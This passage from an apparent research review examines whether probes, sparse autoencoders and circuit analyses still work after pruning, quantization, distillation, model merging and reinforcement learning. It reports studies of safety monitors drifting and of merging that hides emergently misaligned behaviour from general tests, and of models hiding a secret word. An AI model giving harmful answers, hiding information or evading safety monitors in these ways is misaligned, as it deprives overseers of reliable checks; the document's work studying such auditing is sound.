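Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning at the same sparsity, so Borobia and colleagues recommend it to developers who care about interpretability. But the perplexities weaken the case for this advice. Wanda's largest advantage was on Gemma 2, where it made the model slightly worse while magnitude pruning badly damaged it. On Gemma 3 at 30% sparsity, the Wanda-pruned model kept more features but predicted text much worse than the magnitude-pruned one. Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda consistently gave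 the better model, but their own figures show magnitude pruning doing better on Gemma 3 at 20%, 30% and 40%.

Many of the conditions are poor evidence about models that anyone would use. A model that guesses uniformly at random has a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is about 260,000 for Gemma 3. Gemma 3's perplexity was near that level after Wanda removed 60% of its weights, and well above it after magnitude pruning removed 50%. Llama with 30% of its weights removed by Wanda is among the conditions closest to a usable product, and its perplexity rose from 17.7 to 20.9.

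Surprisingly, 17% of features still matched in a model that had nearly stopped predicting text. A shared starting point could explain some of these matches, because the comparisons between original and pruned models used the same reference seed. Dictionaries trained from different random seeds on one unchanged model matched in only 1% to 4% of features.

### Rare features

The most surprising result in the pruning study is that features that fire rarely often survived better than features that fire frequently. Borobia and colleagues sorted the features in each original dictionary into fifths by firing rate. When magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth survived but only 15% of the most frequent fifth. In 11 of 17 conditions, the survival rate fell at every step from the rarest fifth to the most frequent. Model collapse doesn't explain this, because Llama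 hadn't collapsed when Wanda removed 30% of its weights, yet 96% of its rarest fifth survived and only 57% of its most frequent.

This might encourage an auditor, since many dangerous topics come up rarely, but it could be an artifact of the shared seed. The researchers suggest that removing weights is more likely to disturb frequent features because they depend on weights that many computations share. Alternatively, a feature that seldom fires receives few updates during the dictionary's training, so it may stay close to its random starting direction. If both dictionaries started from the same point, rare features would match whether or not the model still used them.

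With Duan's fixed dictionary, which avoids that problem, frequent features still failed more often under both rounding and pruning, so the effect is unlikely to be entirely an artifact. But firing rate mattered less in Duan's data than peak activation did, so a rare feature isn't necessarily safe if its peak activation is also low. Features that survive aren't necessarily more important, either. In Borobia's tests, removing a matched feature changed the model's output about as much as removing an unmatched one.

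### Reusing a dictionary on a pruned model

Borobia and colleagues tested whether Google's published SAEs, trained on the original model, can still describe the pruned model's activations. The SAE left 1.1% of the variance unexplained on the original Gemma 3 1B, 2.4% after Wanda had removed half the weights, and 7.7% after magnitude pruning. The researchers conclude that auditors can keep using such SAEs up to 50% sparsity under Wanda.

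At that sparsity, however, Gemma 3 had a perplexity of 34,020, meaning it could barely predict text. Reconstructing the activations of such a model is a very weak test of a dictionary. The dictionary's average of 11 active features per token also stayed almost the same, so checking that number would not have revealed the problem either.

Gupte and colleagues also removed half the weights of Gemma-2-2B with Wanda, but their pruned model had a loss of 3.125 on their test text, equivalent to a perplexity of about 23. Borobia and colleagues measured a perplexity of 904 for the same model, method and sparsity. Different test text can't easily explain a gap that large, and Borobia and colleagues call their own baseline for the unpruned model anomalous. The collapse on Gemma 2 may therefore be partly an artifact of how they measured it.

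Gupte and colleagues compared the original SAE with one trained on the pruned model and with a third that they made by pruning the original SAE's own weights. For the residual stream at layer 12, the results were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Loss with the SAE in place |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% | 3.234 |
| Original, with 25% of its weights removed | 86.7% | 3.219 |
| Original, with 50% of its weights removed | 82.8% | 3.297 |
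| Trained on the pruned model | 88.3% | 3.297 |

The new SAE explained slightly more variance, but the old one preserved the model's predictions slightly better. Removing a quarter of the old SAE's weights changed little. Since the old SAE already worked this well unpruned, pruning it mainly saves storage. There is no sign here that pruning the SAE adapts its dictionary to the pruned model.

The researchers also tested whether the features represented different facts separately. They edited the features for one attribute, such as a city's country, and scored whether that attribute changed while the others stayed the same. In the residual stream, the new SAE scored higher on all three city attributes, and the old one scored higher on all three Nobel laureate attributes. For the output of the layer's feed-forward block, the lightly pruned SAE scored higher than the new one on all six attributes,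 in one case by 0.47 to 0.19.

An SAE trained on a model should normally suit that model better than one built for another, so the new SAEs may have done worse because they were less well trained than Google's. If so, the result would still support reusing Google's SAEs in practice, because most auditors can't match Google's training budget. But it would not show that the old features have kept their meaning. The study also didn't cover quantization.

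### Explanations that change more than predictions

Predictions and the reasons for them are easier to compare in image classifiers. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) rounded the weights of five networks that had to tell pizza from steak, or motorbikes from bicycles. Accuracy fell only slightly. The paper then used two methods to map which parts of a picture mattered to the prediction. Grad-CAM calculates how the score for a class depends on each region in the network's last convolutional layer, while LIME repeatedly alters parts of the picture and records how the prediction changes. The table shows the average correlation between the original and quantized networks' maps.

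| Network | LIME, 8-bit | LIME, 4-bit | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| VGG19 | 0.963 | 0.831 | 0.982 | 0.958 |
| ResNet18 | 0.825 | 0.556 | 0.878 | 0.715 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.384 | 0.284 | 0.811 | 0.748 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.228 | 0.109 | 0.670 | 0.593 |

Architecture mattered more than the number of bits. DenseNet161's explanations changed less at 4 bits than EfficientNet-B0's did at 8. Rabbi and colleagues credit DenseNet's dense connections, which give each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, but they did not test this by changing the connections. LIME also alters its inputs at random, and this randomness may account for some of the low correlations. Running LIME repeatedly on the unquantized network would show how much.

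Quantization could make a prediction less certain without changing its label. On one bicycle picture, EfficientNet-B0's confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.54 at 8 bits. Where the label changed, the Grad-CAM maps from before and after quantization were negatively correlated on average, so errors tended to occur when the network had begun to rely on a different part of the image.

The new maps still described the new networks fairly well. When the researchers covered the regions that a map marked as important, confidence fell by about as much in the quantized networks as in the originals, and it recovered when they restored those regions. The explanations had drifted, in the sense used for probes, but rerunning the method on the compressed network produced usable ones. These were small convolutional networks with only two classes, so the ranking of architectures can't be used to make predictions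 about language models.

Explanations that language models write about their own answers seem less sensitive to quantization. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) tested six models under three quantization methods and found that the quality of these explanations fell by at most 4.4%. No single method was best for accuracy, explanation quality and faithfulness, so choosing a method by accuracy alone may not preserve the explanations best.

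## Distillation and merging: what a model inherits from the models it is made from

Distillation and merging each build a new model from more than one existing model. An auditor may already have probes, a feature dictionary or a circuit diagram for one of those models. Whether these also apply to the new model depends largely on which model's weights it started from, and developers use "distillation" for two procedures that start from different weights.

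In the original procedure, a small student model learns to reproduce a larger teacher's output probabilities. If the teacher gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, the probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how evenly the probabilities spread. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at $T = 1$, and 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at $T = 2$, so a higher temperature teaches the student more about how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. Training narrows the gap between the two models' distributions. The objective contains only outputs, so the student may compute them in any way it can.

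In the other procedure, developers fine-tune an existing base model on text that a stronger model wrote. The DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Llama-3.1-8B has all of Llama's layers, with altered weights, and only its training text comes from R1. Of the existing auditing tools, therefore, only those built for Llama might still work on it.

### A base model trained on a stronger model's answers

Tsatsos fitted a harmfulness probe to each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model, its DeepSeek-R1 distillation and its developer's chat version. Each test used types of prompt that were absent from the probe's training data. Tsatsos also measured how far the *safety direction* had rotated in each successor. This direction runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones.

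| Base model | AUROC on the base | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: change in AUROC | Chat: rotation | Chat: change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The error margins allow for somewhat larger losses, up to about 0.045 for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But the results were similar on a second set of prompts, from the benchmark OR-Bench. The distilled models changed by −0.015 to +0.042, and all four chat models improved. The result also doesn't depend on a lucky choice of layer. When Tsatsos tried a simpler probe at every layer of every network, the worst loss was 0.030.

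Tsatsos concludes that the size of the rotation does not predict the change in AUROC, but the table is less clear. The three successors that rotated most are the only three whose AUROC fell, and across all eight the correlation between rotation and change in AUROC is about −0.78. On OR-Bench the correlation is only about −0.37, and eight successors of four related base models are too few to settle the question. Any effect of the rotation is still small. Under the cosine rule for frozen probes, a 35-degree rotation would lower Llama's AUROC from 0.908 to about 0.86, but the measured AUROC was 0.897.

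### Why a rotated direction can still work

The cosine rule assumes that the prompts of each class spread equally in every direction, but in a real model they vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others.

Suppose each class has a spread of 1 along the probe's direction and $r$ along a second direction, and the successor turns the whole arrangement by an angle $\theta$ towards the second one. Along the probe's direction, the distance between the classes shrinks by a factor of $\cos\theta$, but the spread shrinks too if $r$ is below 1. The old probe keeps this share of the separation:

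$$\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{\cos^2\theta + r^2\sin^2\theta}}.$$

With $r = 1$, this is the cosine rule, and the probe keeps 82% after a 35-degree rotation. With $r = 0.5$, it keeps 94% after the same rotation. If the prompts do not vary along the second direction, the probe loses nothing.

On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly fitted probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine rule predicts. This would be expected if part of the rotation went into directions along which prompts barely vary, but Tsatsos did not measure the spread directly and calls the pattern exploratory. The pattern doesn't appear in the chat models, where the share was above the prediction in two families and below it in the other two. The AUROC also held up partly because the classes were easier to separate in the successors than in the base models, so a probe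 could lose a tenth of the available separation and still score about as well as before.

Distillation seems to have turned the whole space by roughly 30 to 35 degrees, rather than specifically altering how the model represents harm, so an auditor shouldn't read a rotation of that size in the safety direction as evidence of tampering with safety. Tsatsos compared the safety direction with 38 control directions built from labels unrelated to safety. Of these, 35 came from dividing the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three depended on whether a prompt began with "How", whether it contained a capitalised word after the first, and whether it was longer than the median. The safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group-based directions in three families and slightly less than all of them in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The direction for prompt length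 rotated further than the safety direction in every family. Tsatsos measured only the angles of the controls, so they can't be used to tell whether other probes would still work after distillation.

Reusing the probe as an alarm is riskier than these AUROCs suggest. The probes flagged about a third of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% of them on the distilled models. Shire and Kim found the same failure after instruction tuning. An auditor who reuses a base model's probe on a distilled model needs to reset its threshold.

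Tsatsos also probed only the end of plain-text prompts. *Represented but misread* found a loss at the position where a model forms its answer. This loss also occurred in the reasoning version of OLMo 3, where refitted probes lost 0.41 and 0.70 standard deviations of separation on two sets of texts. An auditor monitoring a distilled model's long chains of reasoning can't assume that a probe will transfer as well there as it does on prompts.

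### Students with half the layers

Distillation on output probabilities is often accompanied by a much larger change to the network's architecture. For example, DistilGPT-2 has six layers, while its teacher GPT-2 has twelve. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared how the two models continue a sequence of numbers placed among other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They scored each model by subtracting the logit of the last number in the prompt from the logit of the correct next number. GPT-2 scored 6.11 and DistilGPT-2 scored 3.75.

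To find each circuit, they replaced each component's output, one component at a time, with its average over scrambled prompts, and kept the components whose replacement lowered the score by at least 20%. They then worked out what the important attention heads (which move information between tokens) were doing.

| What the head does | Drop when removed, GPT-2 | Drop when removed, DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
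| Detects numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moves them to the last position | 42% | 73% |
| Computes the next number | 35% | 78% |
| Detects repeated items | 28% | no such head |

The student kept three of the teacher's four roles. It also seems to have merged two of the teacher's feed-forward blocks into one. The student has no close counterpart to another of the teacher's blocks, which pushed the answer towards the last number in the prompt, a wrong answer.

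The percentages exaggerate how much more the student relies on each head, because its starting score was lower. Removing one of the three shared heads lowered the score by 2.0 to 2.5 logits in GPT-2 and by 2.7 to 3.3 in DistilGPT-2. The averages over all components also exaggerate the difference, because each student has half as many layers as its teacher, so the average would double even if the total effect stayed the same. Removing one component lowered performance by an average of 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT-2. The figures were 6.3% and 16.9% for BERT, an older Google model, and its student DistilBERT, and 0.8% and 2.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and its student Minitron-4B. These increases range from 2.6-fold to fourfold, which is more than the doubling expected from having fewer layers, so the students do rely more on single components.

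### Clearer or more brittle?

DistilGPT-2's circuit is clearer than GPT-2's by the usual measure. It was much smaller and reproduced nearly the same share of its own model's score (80%, against 81% for GPT-2's), though DistilGPT-2 also had half as many components to begin with. The head that computes the next number had a cleaner role as well. When Haskins and Adams converted that head's output into scores for the words in the vocabulary, the correct next number was among the top five in 97% of examples for DistilGPT-2 and 87% for GPT-2. The last number in the prompt was among the top five in only 4% of examples for DistilGPT-2, compared with 59% for GPT-2.

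Brittleness can help an auditor. Backup components can make up for the loss of another component, as they did in Gupta and colleagues' rounding experiment. A brittle model has fewer backups, so removing a component shows more clearly what it contributes. Having fewer backups could also make the model less reliable, and Haskins and Adams expect distilled students to cope worse with unfamiliar inputs, but removing components tests this only indirectly.

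Compression can also make components harder to label. In DistilBERT, the head that detects numbers seemed to also encode the context around each token. Removing it eliminated the student's performance, while removing the equivalent head from the teacher lowered performance by only 7%. Probes also don't always work better on a model with a clearer circuit. A probe for the next number reached 94% accuracy at its best layer in GPT-2 and 78% in DistilGPT-2, perhaps simply because the student is worse at the task.

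Comparing circuits by hand takes a long time, so Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score. It matches each of the teacher's components to the most similar one in the student and averages

$$S \cdot (1 - |I_T - I_S|),$$

where $S$ is the similarity of their activations, and $I_T$ and $I_S$ are their effects on the task, each divided by the largest effect in the same model. The pair scored 0.95 on number sequences. They also scored 0.92 on the "Alice and Bob" name task, which GPT-2 solves and DistilGPT-2 does not. Dividing by the largest effect discards how well each model performs, and a pair of components that both contribute nothing gets full marks for agreement on influence. Haskins and Adams recommend the score for choosing between students with similar accuracy, which avoids the worst of this problem. It shouldn't serve as evidence that a student has inherited a working circuit.

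### One circuit collapses, another survives

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, examined the failure on the name task more closely. GPT-2 chose the right name in 94.8% of 1,000 prompts and DistilGPT-2 in 35.2%. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so DistilGPT-2 systematically preferred the wrong one. It may favour whichever name appears more often, though the researchers did not test this. The layer that contributed most to the right answer added 2.74 logits in GPT-2 but only 0.017 in DistilGPT-2. GPT-2 also has "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the end. None of the similar heads in DistilGPT-2 selected the correct name.

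On a different task, the student, DistilGPT-2, did nearly as well as its teacher, GPT-2. A model should predict a number above 32 after the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 put 85.5% of its probability on valid years, and DistilGPT-2 put 75.0%. An attention head in GPT-2's layer 9 compares the years. A head in the student's layer 4 attended to the same tokens, and the two heads' attention patterns had an average correlation of 0.945.

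A matching attention pattern suggests but doesn't prove that a student head does the same job as the teacher's. In the name task, some student heads had correlations of up to 0.78 with GPT-2's name movers but didn't do the same job. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they did not verify the whole causal chain in the student, but they did confirm that two early heads, which encode the starting year, have nearly as much influence in the student as in the teacher.

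Haskins and Adams describe the comparison head as having been actively remapped into a shallower network, and suggest that circuits survive distillation when their steps fit into the student's depth. A simpler explanation is that the head was copied along with its layer, since DistilGPT-2 began as a copy of every other layer of GPT-2. The paper's results support this. All three heads that the two models share in the number task have the same index within their layers (4, 11 and 1), and the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9 correspond to the student's layers 2, 3 and 4. With twelve heads per layer, three such matches would rarely occur by chance. If the head was copied, training on the teacher's outputs only had to keep it working. The name circuit needs a longer chain of heads across many layers, so removing half the layers could break it even if some of its name movers were copied. Two circuits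 in one pair of models are not enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

How well a teacher's feature dictionary works on its student also depends on which layers are paired. Faumi and Sumanathilaka applied GPT-2's published SAEs to DistilGPT-2. At layer 5 of both models, the features' values had a correlation of only 0.09, and the reconstruction error was 35 times the teacher's. Pairing layers at the same relative depth raised the correlation to about 0.53 in the middle and late layers. Even there, the features fired at roughly half their strength in the teacher, a difference that correlation doesn't measure. An auditor would need to find the right layer before using the old dictionary, and many of its labels would still be unreliable.

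The researchers take their results as evidence that perplexity can't reveal whether a circuit survived. Perplexity did indicate a problem here, rising by about 50% on both test sets, but it didn't show which ability the model had lost. Testing the model on a few hundred prompts for the name task would have shown that without access to its internals.

### How developers merge models

The simplest way to merge $N$ models is to average each weight over all of them:

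$$W_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} W_t.$$

Task arithmetic first subtracts the base model's weights from each fine-tuned model's, then adds the differences back with a chosen strength $\lambda$:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{base}} + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{N}(W_t - W_{\text{base}}).$$

Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base model and 1.3 and 0.9 in two fine-tuned versions. Averaging the fine-tuned weights gives 1.1. Task arithmetic gives 1.08 with $\lambda = 0.4$ and is the same as averaging with $\lambda = 1/2$. TIES, a more elaborate method, discards small differences from the base model and, where the fine-tuned models disagree about the direction of a change, keeps only the changes in the dominant direction.

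Averaging works because the models share a starting point. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that fine-tuned versions of one base model tend to lie in the same low-loss region, so interpolating between their weights usually gives a good model too. This generally isn't true of models trained from different random seeds. According to *Model Merging* (2026), companies often fine-tune a model several times with different settings and average the results instead of choosing the best one.

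A shared base doesn't guarantee that a given weight still has the same role in every version. *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (Chaichana, Trachu et al., 2025) argues that separate fine-tuning can rearrange features, so that averaging position by position mixes weights with different functions. It merges the models in a shared set of directions instead. *Superpose Singular Features for Model Merging* (Qiu, Wu and Yao, 2025) presents a method designed to preserve each model's feature directions. Both papers judge the merged models by task performance, so their results don't show whether a probe or dictionary built before the merge would still work. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) does use sparse autoencoders, but it applies them to the weights to carry out the merge.

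### An illustration with two rotated models

Because there is so little direct evidence, this made-up example shows what averaging could do to a probe. The base is the hypothetical model used earlier to explain drift, with classes 3 standard deviations apart. Two fine-tuned versions each rotate the class direction by 30 degrees. Assume that averaging the weights also averages the activations, and that the spread within each class stays the same. The first assumption is exact for a single linear layer with the same input, but only approximate for a whole network.

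| Model | Distance between classes | Rotation from base | AUROC, base model's probe | AUROC, refit probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.00 | 0° | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Either fine-tuned version | 3.00 | 30° | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| Merge, if they rotated in opposite directions | 2.60 | 0° | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Merge, if they rotated in unrelated directions | 2.81 | 22° | 0.967 | 0.976 |

If the rotations are opposite, they cancel, and the merged model's direction is the same as the base model's. The parts that cancelled had carried some of the separation, so even a refit probe does slightly worse. An auditor who checked only the angle would miss that merging had partly erased the signal. Unrelated rotations may be more typical, because a space of several thousand dimensions has so many directions to turn into. They cancel less, and the merged model's direction ends up closer to the base model's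 than either parent's was.

Merging weakens a concept more when only one parent has it. If fine-tuning gave one model a new distinction with a separation of 3 and the other model lacks it, the merged model has a separation of 1.5, and a refit probe's AUROC is 0.86.

### What researchers have measured on merged models

The most direct evidence comes from *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (Sigrist and Waldis, 2025). Sigrist and Waldis used five methods to merge the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B with the math version and, separately, with the code version. They then trained linear probes on the last layer of every model to test how well that layer encoded more than 160 linguistic properties.

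On benchmarks, the merged models mostly performed between their parents or worse than both. Yet probes often read information about word and sentence structure more accurately from the merged model than from either parent, especially in merges with the mathematics model. In the illustration, a refit probe never does better on the merge than on its parents, so the illustration must leave out some effect of averaging. Sigrist and Waldis suggest that the parents encode complementary information about structure. Simple averaging and SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, generally preserved more information than TIES.

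This is evidence that merging need not make a model harder to probe, but it covers one family of models, only the last layer, and properties of grammar that few safety auditors look for. The probes were also new ones, fitted to each model. Nobody seems to have published the test that an auditor would most want, which is to apply one parent's frozen probe or dictionary to a merge of separately trained models. (Duan's merged adapters were each folded back into their own base model, so nothing else could interfere with them.)

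Two less direct results have different implications for reusing a parent's tools. *SE-Merging* (2025) found that a merged model's activations on a task fall into the same cluster as those of the parent trained for that task. This would favour reusing that parent's tools, although activations could easily shift enough to ruin a threshold and still stay in the same cluster. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) examined individual neurons in merged translation models and reported that merging suppressed features specific to one language, mainly in the upper layers, while meaning shared across languages seemed to survive better. This resembles the difference in the illustration between a concept that both parents have and one that only one parent has.

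### Traits that merging dilutes

Behavioural tests show a similar pattern, including one result that is troubling for auditors. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) studies adapters trained to give bad advice on a narrow subject, such as medicine or finance. Models with these adapters also become *emergently misaligned*, meaning that they give harmful answers to questions unrelated to that training. When the researchers merged the medical and financial adapters, the broad misalignment stayed at 83% to 96% of the level expected from the parents. It fell to 1% or less when they merged the medical adapter equally with a benign one.

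Merging reduced the narrow harm less than the broad misalignment. In Qwen2.5-14B, when the benign adapter made up 40% of the mixture, the model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. A developer who merged a suspicious adapter into a harmless one and then asked general questions might conclude that the problem was gone. An internal probe might still find the trait, since half of the separation remains after an equal merge in the illustration. Zhou and Rodolà did not test this, because they scored the models' answers.

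Merging can also preserve one safety behaviour while degrading another. Choudhary and Chaudhary (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to classify how harmful a request is and another to refuse attempts to get around its safeguards. With each of four merging methods, the merged model still refused 81% to 85% of these attempts, but its classification accuracy was at most 12.9%. The two sets of weight changes were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.011), so they did not directly oppose each other. The refusal training had made larger changes, and these dominated the merge. It remains unclear whether the merged model no longer represented how harmful a request was or still represented it without using it in its answers. A probe refit on the merged model could distinguish the two.

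Merging auditing tools can also lose abilities that joint training would provide. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Zhou and Rodolà merged one oracle trained to classify activations with another trained to answer questions about system prompts, and compared the result with an oracle trained on both tasks together. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's classification ability. But when the oracles had to extract a secret word that the examined model was hiding, the joint oracle succeeded in 23.7% of cases, the best merge in 12.6%, and neither parent in more than 9.5%. On Qwen3-8B, the best weighted combination of the changes that training made to the two parents could reproduce only 37% of the change that joint training made, measured by squared size. The rest came from training on both tasks at once.

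## Reinforcement learning: small changes or more diffuse circuits?

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives a model only problems and a rule for marking its answers, whereas most of the training covered so far gives it text or another model's probabilities to imitate. Developers now routinely add this stage after supervised fine-tuning, usually to improve mathematics or coding. Several comparisons find that it changes a model's features much less than supervised training does, which would make it easier to reuse earlier probes and dictionaries. But a study of circuits finds that it spreads the model's computation over more connections, which would make that computation harder to trace.

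### Learning from marks instead of examples

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, write both kinds of training as one update rule. For a problem $q$ and an answer $o$ with $|o|$ tokens, the weights move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_t c_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}),$$

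where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each token. A positive $c_t$ makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the answer comes from a fixed dataset and $c_t$ is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answer itself, and $c_t$ depends on the mark.

In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model attempts each problem several times, and $c_t$ depends mainly on how an attempt's mark $r_i$ compares with the others:

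$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

Suppose two of a model's eight attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token in a right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and every token in a wrong one gets about −0.6. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the rewards. The model therefore learns only from text it can already produce, which is one reason to expect smaller internal changes than from copying another model's writing.

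### The same problems, two kinds of training

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning. The supervised copies learned from worked solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B. The reinforcement learning copies were trained with GRPO, using eight attempts per problem and a reward for the correct final answer.

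Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 rose from 40.0% to 69.2% with supervised training and to 71.4% with reinforcement learning. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its accuracy fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after supervised training but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

To compare the internals, Shi and colleagues trained a crosscoder, the shared dictionary for two models described in the section on instruction tuning, on the middle layer of each tuned model and its base. They scored every feature $k$ by its normalised relative norm,

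$$\text{NRN}_k = \frac{\|d_k^{\text{tuned}}\|_1}{\|d_k^{\text{base}}\|_1 + \|d_k^{\text{tuned}}\|_1},$$

where $d_k$ is the feature's direction in each model and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of its coordinates. A feature that both models use equally scores 0.5. A score of 0.8 means that the direction is four times as large in the tuned model, and a score near 1 means that only the tuned model has the feature.

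After either kind of training, most features scored close to 0.5, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially towards both ends. Supervised training left a substantial number of features above 0.8, some of them close to 1, and a noticeable group near 0 that had almost disappeared from the tuned model. Reinforcement learning left very few at either end. Shi and colleagues found the same contrast in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and again when they trained one crosscoder on the base model and both tuned versions.

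Their crosscoders used the sparsity penalty that Minder and colleagues showed can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. Some features that seem new in the supervised models may therefore be old ones that became stronger. The reinforcement learning finding is more reliable, because few features looked exclusive even though the method tends to exaggerate exclusivity.

The experiment can't show that the type of feedback caused the difference. The supervised runs used a learning rate 50 times higher, which alone could move the weights further. They also trained the model to reproduce another model's style of reasoning, so the two versions shared problems but not training text. Developers often use much higher learning rates and a stronger model's solutions for supervised training, so the comparison is still informative about common recipes. A supervised run on the model's own correct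 answers, at the lower learning rate, would show how much the reward itself matters.

Shi and colleagues also looked for the features behind the improvement on subjects other than mathematics. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right, and kept the features that were more active in the trained model on all five general benchmarks. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. On OpenBookQA, setting the 50 features to zero made the trained Qwen3-4B fail 46% of these questions, and amplifying them in the base model made it answer 36% correctly.

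An auditor could easily read through 50 features, but those percentages probably overstate how much the features explain. The test used only questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, so any disturbance to the trained model could only lower its score. OpenBookQA has four options, so if the base model switched at random to one of the other three, it would correct about a third of its failures. Repeating the test with randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to these 50.

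### How little the activations move

Tsatsos compared each prompt's activations before and after training. The cosine similarity was at least 0.9998 for the available models trained only by reinforcement learning, and 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. If the vectors keep their length, the activations changed by at most 2% of that length in the first group and by 28% to 65% in the second. A 2% change could still affect a threshold, because much of an activation may be common to all prompts and the part that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones may be small.

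Tsatsos relates this to a finding by Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) that reinforcement learning updates only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. That figure is weaker evidence for an auditor, because the small adapters in Duan's benchmark trained far fewer parameters and still degraded the performance of many frozen probes.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, identified which features changed during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations pooled from the original model and its training checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same direction throughout. Only about ten features changed substantially. The changes were greater near the output, with the largest change in any feature's average activation rising from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27.

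Most of the features that grew were related to format, such as arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical notation and the start of a new reasoning step. Adding their directions to the untrained model's activations reproduced much of training's effect. Training raised the share of answers that were correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%, and adding the directions instead raised it to 19.2%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. In this short run, reinforcement learning mainly taught the model to present answers in a form that the marking program could read.

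The timing matters to anyone who maintains a monitor, because even a short run can contain most of the change. About 86% of the total feature growth came in the first 50 training steps. Shi and colleagues describe a slower process in which the 50 features most specific to the trained model kept changing from one checkpoint to the next. But they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they acknowledge that the features of separately trained crosscoders need not correspond. Small measurement errors could also reorder the top 50 when hardly any features are specific to the trained model.

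### Frozen probes at each stage of training

Models with public checkpoints after each training stage allow a more direct test of old tools. Shire and Kim included five steps between such checkpoints in their study of alarm thresholds. The last training stage for both OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards (*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) lists Tülu 3's stages). The stage before it is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on stored pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how each step affected a probe and threshold set on the checkpoint just before it, with a target of 1% false positives.

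| Step | Training | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first tuned version | Supervised | 5.87 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, next step | DPO | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| OLMo-2-7B, final step | Reinforcement learning | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised version to next | DPO | 0.78 | 82.5% → 77.8% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
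| Tülu 3 8B, final step | Reinforcement learning | 0.91 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

Reinforcement learning changed the false-positive rate by less than 10% in both models, while the supervised step multiplied it almost sixfold. But the supervised step also changed the prompts from plain text to chat format, so the larger shift can't be attributed to training alone.

Shire and Kim describe *Fighting the drift*, an anonymous 2026 submission that compared frozen probes with probes refit at each checkpoint through the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between the two kinds of probe had appeared by the end of the supervised stage. *Represented but misread* reports a similar pattern for behaviour. In two models with public training stages, the way answers used information about a text's authorship changed during supervised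 fine-tuning.

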